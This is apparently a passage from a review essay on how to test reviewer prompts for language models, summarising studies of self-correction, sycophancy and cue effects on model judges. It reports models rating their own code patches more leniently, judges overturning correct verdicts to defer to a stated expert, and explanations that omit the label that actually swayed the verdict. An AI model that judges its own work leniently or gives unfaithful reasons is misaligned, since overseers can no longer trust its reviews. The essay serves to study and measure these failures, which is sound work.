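The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly makes any disturbance die away. By the main theorem, a model has the gap if and only if ρ is at least 1, because the model's own error then persists and keeps the erroneous continuation likely. The theorem assumes that no step can magnify a change without limit, that each state equals the previous state plus a smooth update, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.08 to 1.42 for text models with large gaps and 0.74 to 0.91 for models with small ones.

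The proof also assumes that an outside error enters the model as ordinary text and that the model's own error enters as a disturbance to its states. In Tsui's benchmark, both errors are text that the tester inserted, so the theory's main distinction doesn't match the experiment it is supposed to explain.

Its account of "Wait" has a similar problem. According to the theory, the word works if its effect on the internal states is larger than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and the worked example uses a ρ of 0.95. But by the main theorem, a model with a ρ of 0.95 has no gap for "Wait" to close. For models that do have a gap, Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous. The estimates of ρ may still help predict which models have a gap, but I don't think the theory explains the gap yet.

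### One wrong claim in five conditions

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test of reviewing, because they asked the model to look for errors. They planted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's written reasoning and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks on which it failed to correct the claim. They then told the model "Audit your reasoning so far" and asked it to identify and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong.

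In the baseline condition, the model received only this request. In the other four, it also received a second copy of the wrong claim just before the request. The copy came as a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", the output of a calculator tool, or a system message that presented it as a stored memory. A checksum confirmed that the claim was byte-identical each time. The original stayed in the model's reasoning.

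Another model judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Giving the right answer without saying the claim was wrong did not count. The table shows the results for six of the twelve combinations of model and task, each with 30 tasks. It leaves out the "Wait" condition, which was never more than a few points better than the plain user message in these six.

| Model and task | Audit request only | Copy in a user message | Copy as a calculator result | Copy as a system memory |
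|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logic puzzles | 0.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

In ten of the twelve combinations, at least one of the added copies raised the rate significantly, and nine of these results stayed significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The best placement varied. Llama almost never rejected a wrong sum that appeared to come from a calculator, but it usually rejected the same sum when it appeared as a memory. Models that already did well with the audit request alone had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, always named the error,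 though each condition had only 10 to 13 tasks.

Chen and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement with instructions, which is the part of the study most relevant to reviewer prompts. On the Qwen mathematics tasks, they left the claim in the model's reasoning and replaced the audit request with other wordings. The model named the error in 3.3% of tasks when warned that previous thoughts might contain errors, in 0.0% when warned that the intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, and in 23.3% when asked to restate the intermediate results and then verify them. All three rates were well below the 70.0% for the memory.

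So telling a model to distrust itself seems to be a poor way to make it name a particular mistake. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the audit request included an instruction to identify the error explicitly, and the two warnings, as printed in the paper, did not. Some of the fall from 16.7% may come from the missing instruction.

#### What made the memory effective

The memory condition combined several changes. It gave the claim a visible boundary, described it as a memory, put it in a system message and repeated it. Chen and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on the Qwen mathematics tasks.

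| Form of the claim | Replies that named the error |
|---|---|
| No added copy | 16.7% |
| Second copy inside the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| Copy in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Copy after the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Copy inside a meaningless tag, with no role | 40.0% |
| Copy in a system message, inside a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Copy in a system message, inside a tag reading "note" | 50.0% |
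| Copy in a system message, inside a tag reading "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| Copy in a system message, inside a tag reading "memory" | 70.0% |

In the duplication control (second row), repeating the claim in the same place, at the same distance from the audit request, added only 6.7 points, which could be chance. So the repetition doesn't explain the result.

Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that how a claim's source is described matters at least as much as the message role in whether a model names the error. A system message with a nonsense tag did no better than a tag with no role at all, and the rate of naming the error rose to 70.0% only when the tag described the claim as a memory. They conclude that the role label determines whether a model names the error, but the word "memory" also describes the source, so the experiment is not purely a test of placement.

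The size of the effect also depends on the wording of the request. Across five versions of the audit request, the memory raised the rate by between 6.7 and 53.3 points, with an average of about 31. The main experiment used the version with the largest gain. When Chen and colleagues reran the baseline and the memory condition for a later comparison, the rates were 30.0% and 80.0% instead of 16.7% and 70.0%, so a difference of about ten points means little with 30 tasks.

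#### Limits of the experiment

The model had already failed to correct the claim in every task used, so the rates don't measure how often models overlook errors in ordinary use. The added copy also singled out one claim, which was always wrong, whereas a real reviewer has to find the error in the whole chain of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues never presented a correct claim in the same way, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A model that objected to everything labelled as a memory would have scored 100%. They argue that false alarms are unlikely to do much harm, because in another experiment models adopted a false claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. But a model that rejected everything from outside would have done just as well there, so that result doesn't establish their point. They say the natural next experiment is to test correct claims.

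The judge may also have given credit slightly too often. A second model agreed with it on 92.5% of 200 replies, and in 14 of the 15 disagreements only the original judge had given credit.

The added copies also made little difference to the final answers. With the memory, Qwen's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0% and Llama's fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, but neither change was statistically significant.

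Where a claim was placed affected answers much more in the other experiment, which used tasks that Qwen had originally solved. Qwen gave a false claim as its final answer 83.3% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source. That 3.3% rose to 70.0% when the prompt told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

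### Naming an error and getting the right answer

Given only the audit request, Qwen flagged the incorrect claim in 16.7% of the tasks but reached the right answer in 76.7%. Llama never flagged it but reached the right answer in 70.0%. So in most of these tasks, the model must have derived the correct value without flagging the earlier one as wrong.

Whether the model "detected" the error depends on what the word means. It may have compared the two values, found that they conflicted and moved on without mentioning it. It may also have solved the problem again from the beginning without returning to the wrong claim. Both would produce the same reply. Chen and colleagues prefer a version of the second explanation, suggesting that models can check such a claim but have not learned to treat a piece of their own reasoning as something separate that they can reject. A probe of the model's final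 layer could not predict which replies would name the error, so the internal evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

This difference matters for a reviewer. Suppose someone asks the model to check the clinic summary and then state the difference in attendance. If the model answers "15 percentage points" without mentioning the summary's 25, it will pass a test that scores only the answer. But the person who wrote the summary still won't know that it contains a mistake, and may publish it.

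*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as three abilities that researchers can measure separately. A test of reviewer prompts should score at least whether the reply names the error and whether any corrected value is right. If a prompt improves only the first score, it may have changed what the model reports but not what it can work out. That can still be useful, since people can act only on what the model reports.

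### Rating its own code

Khullar and colleagues used errors that models made themselves instead of planting them. They asked ten models to write patches, or proposed code changes, for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. To make plausible but wrong patches common, they chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve. They used the benchmark's tests to check whether each patch was correct.

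The models then rated the correctness of the patches on the same scale in three formats. In the first, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the second, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In the third, the patch was in an assistant message, and the user asked for a rating afterwards.

| Format in which GPT-5 rated its own patches | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation, patch in a user message | 0.99 |
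| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 |
| Later turn of the conversation | 0.92 |

When GPT-5 rated its patches in the conversation that produced them, the ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of correct ones, so it became worse at telling the two apart.

When another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, even in the formats that made the patches look like Claude's own work. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that asking for a rating in a later turn makes any model more generous. It also shows that a test on fixed examples can mislead, because a developer who tried the later-turn format on another model's patches would find no problem, and would then get worse results from a model reviewing its own.

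Real authorship alone didn't have much effect either. In the forum discussion, the researchers reported little sign that models favoured their own patches in a new conversation with no cues about the author. The leniency appeared mainly when the model had really written the patch and it was also placed as the model's own. In the terms of the earlier clinic test, this is an interaction between real author and placement, and a test that varies only one of them could miss it.

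One reader noticed that most models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, and asked whether the dataset was too easy or the ratings carried little signal. Another possible explanation from the same discussion is that the effect comes from having the work in the context twice. The duplication control by Chen and colleagues makes this less likely, but it used a wrong claim in a mathematics problem, so it can't rule out this explanation for patches.

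Khullar and colleagues also found similar leniency when models judged the safety of their own actions.

#### Saying who wrote it

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect by itself. Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in a user message and told the model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average harmfulness ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions.

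Other tests with labels had similar results. In *The Quiet Bundling*, a study of coding agents, researchers gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code labelled as its own company's. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test in which models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. Ratings shifted by less than 0.2 points out of ten for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The shift was larger for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.6 in between.

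Telling a model "a colleague wrote this, be honest" probably won't do much to stop it from going easy on its own draft if the draft is still in its previous reply. Moving the draft to a new conversation is a larger change, and it doesn't require lying about the author.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code it had already written, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce its leniency either. This does not necessarily contradict the small gaps Tsui found in reasoning models, because Tsui instead measured whether a model recovered from a planted error and reached the right answer, which extra reasoning makes easier.

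### Naming and rating compared

Experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Khullar and colleagues both suggest that a model reviews text differently when the text is presented as its own. Chen and colleagues counted how often a model named a claim that was wrong in every trial, so their result may partly reflect a greater readiness to object. Khullar and colleagues used both correct and wrong patches, so the fall in AUROC shows that the model became worse at telling them apart. But a low rating doesn't show that the model could have said what was wrong with the patch.

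They also disagree about planted text. Chen and colleagues found that placement had a large effect when the model had not made the errors itself, whereas Khullar and colleagues found little effect when another model had written the patches. The wording of the requests may explain this. A model asked to audit all the previous reasoning has to pick out a claim to check, and an added copy of the claim shows it which one. If the request is to rate "the above patch", the model has already been told what to rate, so moving the patch to a user message adds less. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

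A third measure is the number of errors a written review finds. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed them under four conditions, three times each.

| What the reviewer saw | Errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
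| New conversation, the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Original conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a new conversation clearly beat a second review in the original one (p = 0.004), but it did not clearly beat a single review there (p = 0.26). It found no more of the planted errors than the single review did. Its small advantage in F1 came from raising fewer findings that matched no planted error, 3.1 per item instead of 4.2. Some of those findings may have been real problems that Song had not planted.

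The first version of the paper also reported a significant advantage over the single review, based on only one of the three runs. Song later excluded one run of the single review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Including that run would have made the advantage significant. The remaining records also contain no raw model output, and the reviews in the new conversation were in a different language from the second reviews, so even the clearer result needs repeating.

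Song's test also leaves out the situation where Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency. Claude wrote the documents, but Song added the errors. To find out whether a reviewer prompt works on a model's own drafts, a tester would have to let the model make its own mistakes, identify them independently, and then run the same prompt on the same drafts in the original conversation and in a new one. Giving the drafts to a different model would change whether the reviewer wrote them as well as where they appear, so it belongs in a separate comparison.

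## Testing whether surrounding statements and earlier messages sway the reviewer

Other parts of a conversation, besides the model's own draft, can affect its review. Someone who sends the clinic summary might add "I've been over the figures and I'm happy with them", or mention that a professor of statistics wrote it. The conversation might also contain reviews of ten other summaries. None of this changes the difference between 75% and 60%. When a model shifts its judgement, without new evidence, towards what a person seems to want or the surrounding text seems to suggest, researchers call it *sycophancy*. People who assign a role such as "independent auditor" often hope it will protect the model from such cues.

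### Crossing the role with a cue

To find out, a tester has to vary the role wording and the cue separately and run all four combinations on the same faulty and clean items. The table shows invented results for 50 faulty and 50 clean summaries, with the sentence "Our statistician has already approved these figures" as the cue.

| Prompt | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 20 | 5 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
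| Neutral request and approval | 12 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Auditor role | 26 | 8 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| Auditor role and approval | 18 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.88 |

The approval sways the model almost as much under the auditor role as under the neutral request, raising c by 0.41 and 0.46 respectively. Testing only the prompts with the approval could suggest that the role protects the model, because hits rise from 12 to 18. But the role adds the same six hits without the approval, because the auditor starts from a lower threshold. If the role were protective, the last row would have stayed close to 26 hits and 8 false alarms.

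The test also needs the opposite cue, such as "our statistician found a mistake in these figures", because a role that makes a model distrustful might help it resist an approval but leave it just as ready to accept an accusation. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that a stable preference can look like flattery when only one direction is tested. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time with a user who said that books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often with a user who said the reverse, so it apparently had a stable preference for books. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, on average 93% of the time.

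The tester should assign the cues at random, because if approvals accompany clean summaries more often than faulty ones, a model that follows them is using real evidence. Testing an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the cue shows how much adding any sentence affects the review.

Some verdicts also change without any cue. To correct for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the cue. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on repetition, so without the subtraction, a cue with no effect would have seemed to sway it.

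No published study seems to vary role wording and a cue independently on both faulty and clean work. Most relevant studies give every model the same reviewer role and vary only the cue. They can show that the role doesn't prevent the cue from having an effect, but not whether the role reduces that effect.

### What the user thinks

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on questions from simulated students. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to the same amount when the student mentioned the right one. The effect reached 30% for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, and 8% for GPT-4o.

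How the user states the opinion matters too. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, stating a right or wrong opinion in 21 ways. Claiming to be an expert, promising to evaluate the reply or begging the model not to disappoint changed accuracy by at most two points beyond the effect of the opinion itself. An opinion attributed to another AI swayed the models less than one attributed to an expert.

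The wording with the strongest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28%, while the next strongest wording cut it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the sense of a shared opinion. But X is also the literal answer to the question, since the user has just said what "we" think, so some of the models may have been answering the question as worded.

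*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's claimed expertise had a negligible effect. According to Seo and colleagues, it also found that models gave way more to "I believe" than to the same belief reported of someone else. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses this contrast to measure sycophancy. A model first judges an unnamed person's action or opinion, then replies to a user who presents it as their own, and the measure is the gap between the two judgements. The equivalent test for the clinic summary would compare "a clinic published this" with "I wrote this".

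Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up than when they judged the two positions side by side. Casual objections, even without reasons, swayed them more than formal critiques. An author who disputes a review could therefore get a fairer second judgement by putting the finding and the rebuttal together in a new conversation than by replying "I don't think that's right".

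#### Roles and agreement

The few studies that vary a model's role measure how often it agrees with users' opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a model one of four personas through the system prompt. Without a persona, the model sided with users' stated views on philosophy, language technology and politics 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, and the persona designed to be objective consistently agreed least. This is some evidence that a role can reduce sycophancy, but the questions have no answer key, so a persona that always disagreed with users would also score well.

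In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave models roles by steering instead of prompting. They recorded patterns of internal states while models played a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate, then added these patterns to the states of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. All three roles made the models favour the user's opinion less. The average reduction in Gemma was 68% of that produced by a pattern built specifically to reduce sycophancy, and in Qwen it was 98%. But random patterns of the same strength also reduced agreement in Qwen, so part of the effect there may come from any disturbance to the model. When steered as a skeptic or a judge, Qwen still gave the correct fact on all 16 factual claims. This is a small test of whether a skeptic can leave correct work alone, and the claims were easy, such as whether water is an element.

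In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), prompts against sycophancy also made critiques of mathematics, arguments and poems less positive on average. As with Overton's harsh grader, a less positive critique is better only if the work deserved it.

#### Newer judges

Current models resist some of these cues. Lukassen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B on choosing the better of two answers. Their prompt told the models to ignore the answers' order and length and the names of the assistants. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or that a famous model had written it, did not reach their threshold for a bias in any of the five. (The threshold was wrong reactions to at least 5 prompts in 100 beyond chance, with 95% confidence.)

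An emotional tone and invented citations still changed verdicts. Adding a fake citation to an answer made the models less likely to choose it, which lowers accuracy only when that answer is the better one. Earlier tests had mostly added the citation to the worse answer, where the same reaction looks like good judgement. A tester should therefore add each cue to faulty and clean work equally often. Some of the citations were implausible, so distrusting them was not necessarily a mistake.

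A reviewer's explanation is not a reliable guide to whether a cue swayed it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose between creative texts labelled with dates. Swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" shifted its verdicts by 16 points in favour of the newer label. Yet across all the models and labels tested, none of the explanations included the label as a reason. The reasons given were clarity, fluency and completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports similar results for a larger set of judges.

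### Who wrote the work, and how the request puts it

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested whether descriptions of a code's author sway a model's security review. A fixed system message told all eight models to act as security reviewers. The code came from 435 pairs of C or C++ snippets, each with one benign snippet and one containing a known security flaw. One prompt attributed the code to the principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero, and another to a newly hired junior developer.

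They also varied the task, asking the model either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of the same guidelines. The table gives the change in percentage points from the more reassuring version to the more alarming one.

| Model | Hits, junior author | False alarms, junior author | Hits, "violations" | False alarms, "violations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
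| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +12.6 | +15.0 | +10.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +18.4 | +29.7 | +25.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +16.1 | +22.0 | +19.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +23.5 | +30.4 | +30.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.1 | +26.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 | +11.5 | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 | +16.9 | +23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +7.6 |

The named author still affected how many flaws the five open models caught when they were given the security-reviewer role. Most of the difference came from the senior engineer's name, which lowered hits well below the rate for a neutral request, whereas the junior's name raised them only slightly. GPT-5.2 did the opposite and flagged more of the senior engineer's code. Claude's average changed very little because it caught 12 flaws only when the junior was the author and 15 only when the senior was,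 so a tester should count changes on individual items as well as totals. Alharbi, by contrast, found no effect of author prestige on reviews of scientific papers.

The task wording affected every model, including the three commercial ones. This matters more to people who write reviewer prompts, because they choose the wording. Adding a sentence about consequences had an even larger average effect. Telling the models that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly lowered hits by about 25 points compared with the neutral request. Warning them about the damage from missed flaws hardly changed hits, perhaps because the models already accounted for that risk.

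Across all the cues and models, false alarms rose almost exactly one point for every point that hits rose. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob, which makes a model more or less willing to flag code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The comparison is fair, but the models could barely make that distinction in the first place. Half the snippets were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the flags were correct, close to what random flagging would give. When a reviewer is nearly guessing, any shift in its threshold changes hits and false alarms about equally. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cues failed to improve detection, but weak evidence that they would leave a competent reviewer's sensitivity unharmed.

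There is also a question of whether the models were wrong to use the author's name. Suppose that misses and false alarms are equally costly. A reviewer who knows how often an author makes mistakes should flag an item when

P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | clean) > P(clean) / P(faulty)

The right-hand side is 1 if half of a junior's files are faulty and 9 if one in ten of a senior's files is, so the reviewer should demand much stronger evidence for the senior's code. Shahriar and colleagues argue that legitimate extra care would not raise false alarms, because a closer look at clean code finds nothing. But a reviewer who can't be certain would be right to lower the threshold for the junior, which would lead to more false alarms.

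Their better argument comes from what the models reported. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable snippets only after being told that the senior engineer had written them. It named the real flaw in two, was partly right about two more and gave a clearly wrong reason for the other five. Knowing who wrote the code can justify more suspicion, but it doesn't justify reporting a flaw that isn't in the code.

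### A verdict from someone else

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether an expert's stated opinion sways model judges that can check the work themselves. Such judges ought to depend less on what others say. The four judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an agent had completed a task. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict without a cue, then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

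The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the kind of task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then failed the work because the expert had. This was the usual pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, other models that compared the two runs concluded that the judge had investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred. Both also reversed more often in runs where they investigated for longer. (Long runs may simply have been the hard cases.)

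Brown and colleagues then varied the cue. A statement that an error was present shifted Sonnet's judgements far more than a request to check for one. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as filler of equal length. So "check whether the totals agree" is safer in a reviewer prompt than "the totals are probably wrong".

They also tried four remedies with Sonnet, so this is the closest available thing to a test that crosses instructions with cues. A change of verdict was harmful on tasks where Sonnet had been right and helpful on tasks where it had been wrong and the note was correct.

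| Remedy | Harmful changes | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist requiring specific evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Written guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

The single line worked best against harmful changes, but it also removed more than half of the helpful ones. It apparently made Sonnet give less weight to any note, without making it better at telling true notes from false ones. By the figures in the table, the line cut the rate of harmful changes by 13 points and the rate of helpful ones by 18, so it leaves more correct verdicts overall whenever the judge would have been right on its own more than about 58% of the time. This holds only for notes that contradict the judge, as all of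 these did. The line also had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer role, because its writers knew exactly what kind of cue was coming.

### An account of checks already done

Agents often return their work with a list of the steps they took, and a long list might reassure a reviewer or give it more to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues' study of compliance checking, varied how much checking an assistant claimed to have done. The assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several criteria, such as good food on a small budget. In each of the 19 tasks, one version of the recommendation met all the criteria and the other violated exactly one. The reviewer always saw the customer review that revealed the violation.

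The prompt told all five models that they were independent quality-control reviewers, warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and instructed them to verify its claims. The recommendation came in four versions. One gave no account of checking, one included a four-step summary, and one included a step for each criterion. The fourth added a claim to have re-examined one criterion, which was false whenever that criterion was the violated one.

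The hit rate stayed between 99.3% and 100% across the four versions, and 98% of hits named the right violation, but false alarms rose. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The false alarm rates of the two frontier models in the study rose much less, from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, and neither trend was statistically significant.

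Many of the wrong rejections occurred because the customer reviews were not labelled with the restaurant they described. About 60% of the models' explanations mentioned this problem. When Chen and colleagues added the labels, the explanations no longer mentioned it and false alarms fell.

| Model | No account → most elaborate, reviews unlabelled | No account → most elaborate, reviews labelled |
|---|---|---|
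| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |

The rise remained even with the labels. Some models counted a criterion as failed when no customer had explicitly confirmed that the restaurant met it. Qwen reported almost the same average confidence when it rejected correct recommendations (94.4 out of 100) as when it accepted them (94.9), so discarding its low-confidence findings would not have helped. Gemma's confidence, however, was almost 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation.

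Chen and colleagues conclude that claims of rigour shift the criterion but do not change sensitivity. The shift in criterion is well supported. The claim about sensitivity is harder to judge because hits were so close to 100%, a problem shared with Jin and Chen's tests of code. A long account might still hide an error that takes some effort to find. Chen and colleagues also argue that length can't explain the rise in rejections, because the longest account did not always draw the most. But the two longest versions differed by only one step. An equally long text that claimed no checking, such as a description of each restaurant's neighbourhood, would have settled whether length mattered.

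This effect is the reverse of what Brown and colleagues found, where models were swayed by a claim that someone had checked the work. The source of the claim may explain the difference. Brown's note came from an outside expert and stated a verdict, while these accounts came from the assistant under review, which the prompt had described as unreliable. The quality-control role might also have produced the extra false alarms, because a model told to verify an assistant's claims has more to verify when the assistant makes more of them. Running the same tasks without that role would test this.

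### Earlier reviews in the same conversation

People often review many items in one conversation to save tokens. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect the next one. Twelve models judged code, online comments or meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 exchanges whose answers were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". In the code tasks, the model acted as a senior code reviewer and answered whether the code was ready for production.

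According to Temkit, the conversation history shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, toward the earlier answers. Five exchanges had as much effect as fifty, and mostly negative histories had about one and a half times the effect of positive ones. The shift was largest for code, so the senior-reviewer role didn't prevent it. It was also about twice as large for items on which a model had been undecided in a new conversation.

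The direction of the effect needs confirming, however, because the paper's formula gives a positive score when a model moves towards the earlier answers, but the reported average is negative. Either the formula's sign or the paper's description is reversed.

#### An audit and a repair

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) examines a different kind of history, in which the model has already found and fixed problems. The model reviewed step-by-step solutions to math problems. Human annotators had judged every step correct in 929 solutions and found an error in another 929, drawn from the same sources in the same proportions. In every condition, a system message told the model that it was "a careful mathematical reasoning auditor", so this experiment can't measure the role's effect either.

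Mazaheri and Mazaheri began some of the audit conversations with an earlier exchange about a different problem. In that exchange, the model had audited a solution, received the request "Now produce the corrected solution", and replied. In a control condition, the earlier exchange was equally long but asked the model only to restate a problem in other words. The audit that followed was identical, character for character, in every condition. The study used three open models, five wordings of the request and eight runs per item, and placed the earlier exchanges before audits of 465 of the correct solutions.

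The earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with the control, across all 15 combinations of model and wording. The table gives the results for the main wording.

| Model | False alarms with no earlier exchange | Change due to the earlier audit and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −4.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −8.8 points |

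In Ministral, an earlier audit that had found an error led to fewer flags, whereas it should have led to more if models simply drifted towards their earlier verdicts. Earlier exchanges about faulty solutions lowered false alarms by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points at all five wordings. The other two models provide no clear test, because 37 of the 50 supposed repairs in Qwen3.6-27B still ended by calling the solution correct, and the further drop in the 35B model was significant at only one wording. No single component explains the effect, since the content of the repair mattered in the Qwen models but not in Ministral, where having reported an error mattered most.

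The results on faulty solutions help distinguish a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity. The criterion shifted towards flagging less in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple comparisons. The change in sensitivity was not significant in any combination, but the test for it was only half as precise. H and F came from separate items, so their errors are independent, and the difference between z(H) and z(F), which is d′, has the same standard error as their sum. The criterion, c, is half of that sum with the sign reversed, so its standard error is half that of d′. A change in d′ therefore has to be twice as large as a change in c to be significant. The estimated change in d′ was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, so sensitivity may have improved slightly.

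The greater leniency did little harm in these tests. With the main wording, the models caught 0.3 to 1.6 points fewer of the faulty solutions, while their false alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points compared with having no earlier exchange. One of the researchers also read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 plainly wrong, 8 defensible under a stricter standard and 1 a probable mistake in the answer key. Objecting less improved a model that rejected 69% of correct solutions, but it could easily make one that rarely objects worse.

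Letting the two Qwen models reason at length before answering lowered their false-alarm rate to about 6%. The earlier audit reduced that rate by just over one percentage point, roughly the same proportional reduction as before. The criterion again shifted without a detectable change in sensitivity. At this lower false-alarm rate, the audit didn't measurably improve overall accuracy.

#### Orders to be strict, and duties to come

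Before the main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested how the models responded to explicit instructions. One sentence urged leniency by saying that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get more criticism for a false alarm than for a miss. It lowered false alarms by 13.9 points in Ministral, 4.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the change in the 35B model could be due to chance. Having done an audit and a repair may therefore have had more effect on the 35B model than an explicit request for leniency.

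A strict instruction raised that model's false alarms by 12.3 points, but a sentence that only restated the task raised them by 6.8, more than half as much. Without this control, a tester would have attributed the whole increase to the demand for strictness. These figures cover only false alarms, so they don't show whether the model also caught more errors under the strict instruction.

In another set of conditions, the prompt included a sentence stating that after the audit, a different model would make the repairs, the same model would make them later, or the same model would have to make them immediately. This resembles a reviewer prompt that includes "you will then fix whatever you find". In the Qwen models, 13 of these comparisons showed a significant change in sensitivity, all of them decreases. Ministral showed one significant change, an increase.

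Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about three points higher when it would have to repair the solution only if it reported an error than when it would have to produce a repair in any case. This is the opposite of what one might expect if extra work discouraged the model from reporting errors. Whatever the cause, testers comparing reviewer prompts should leave later duties out of all of them or state the same duties in each.

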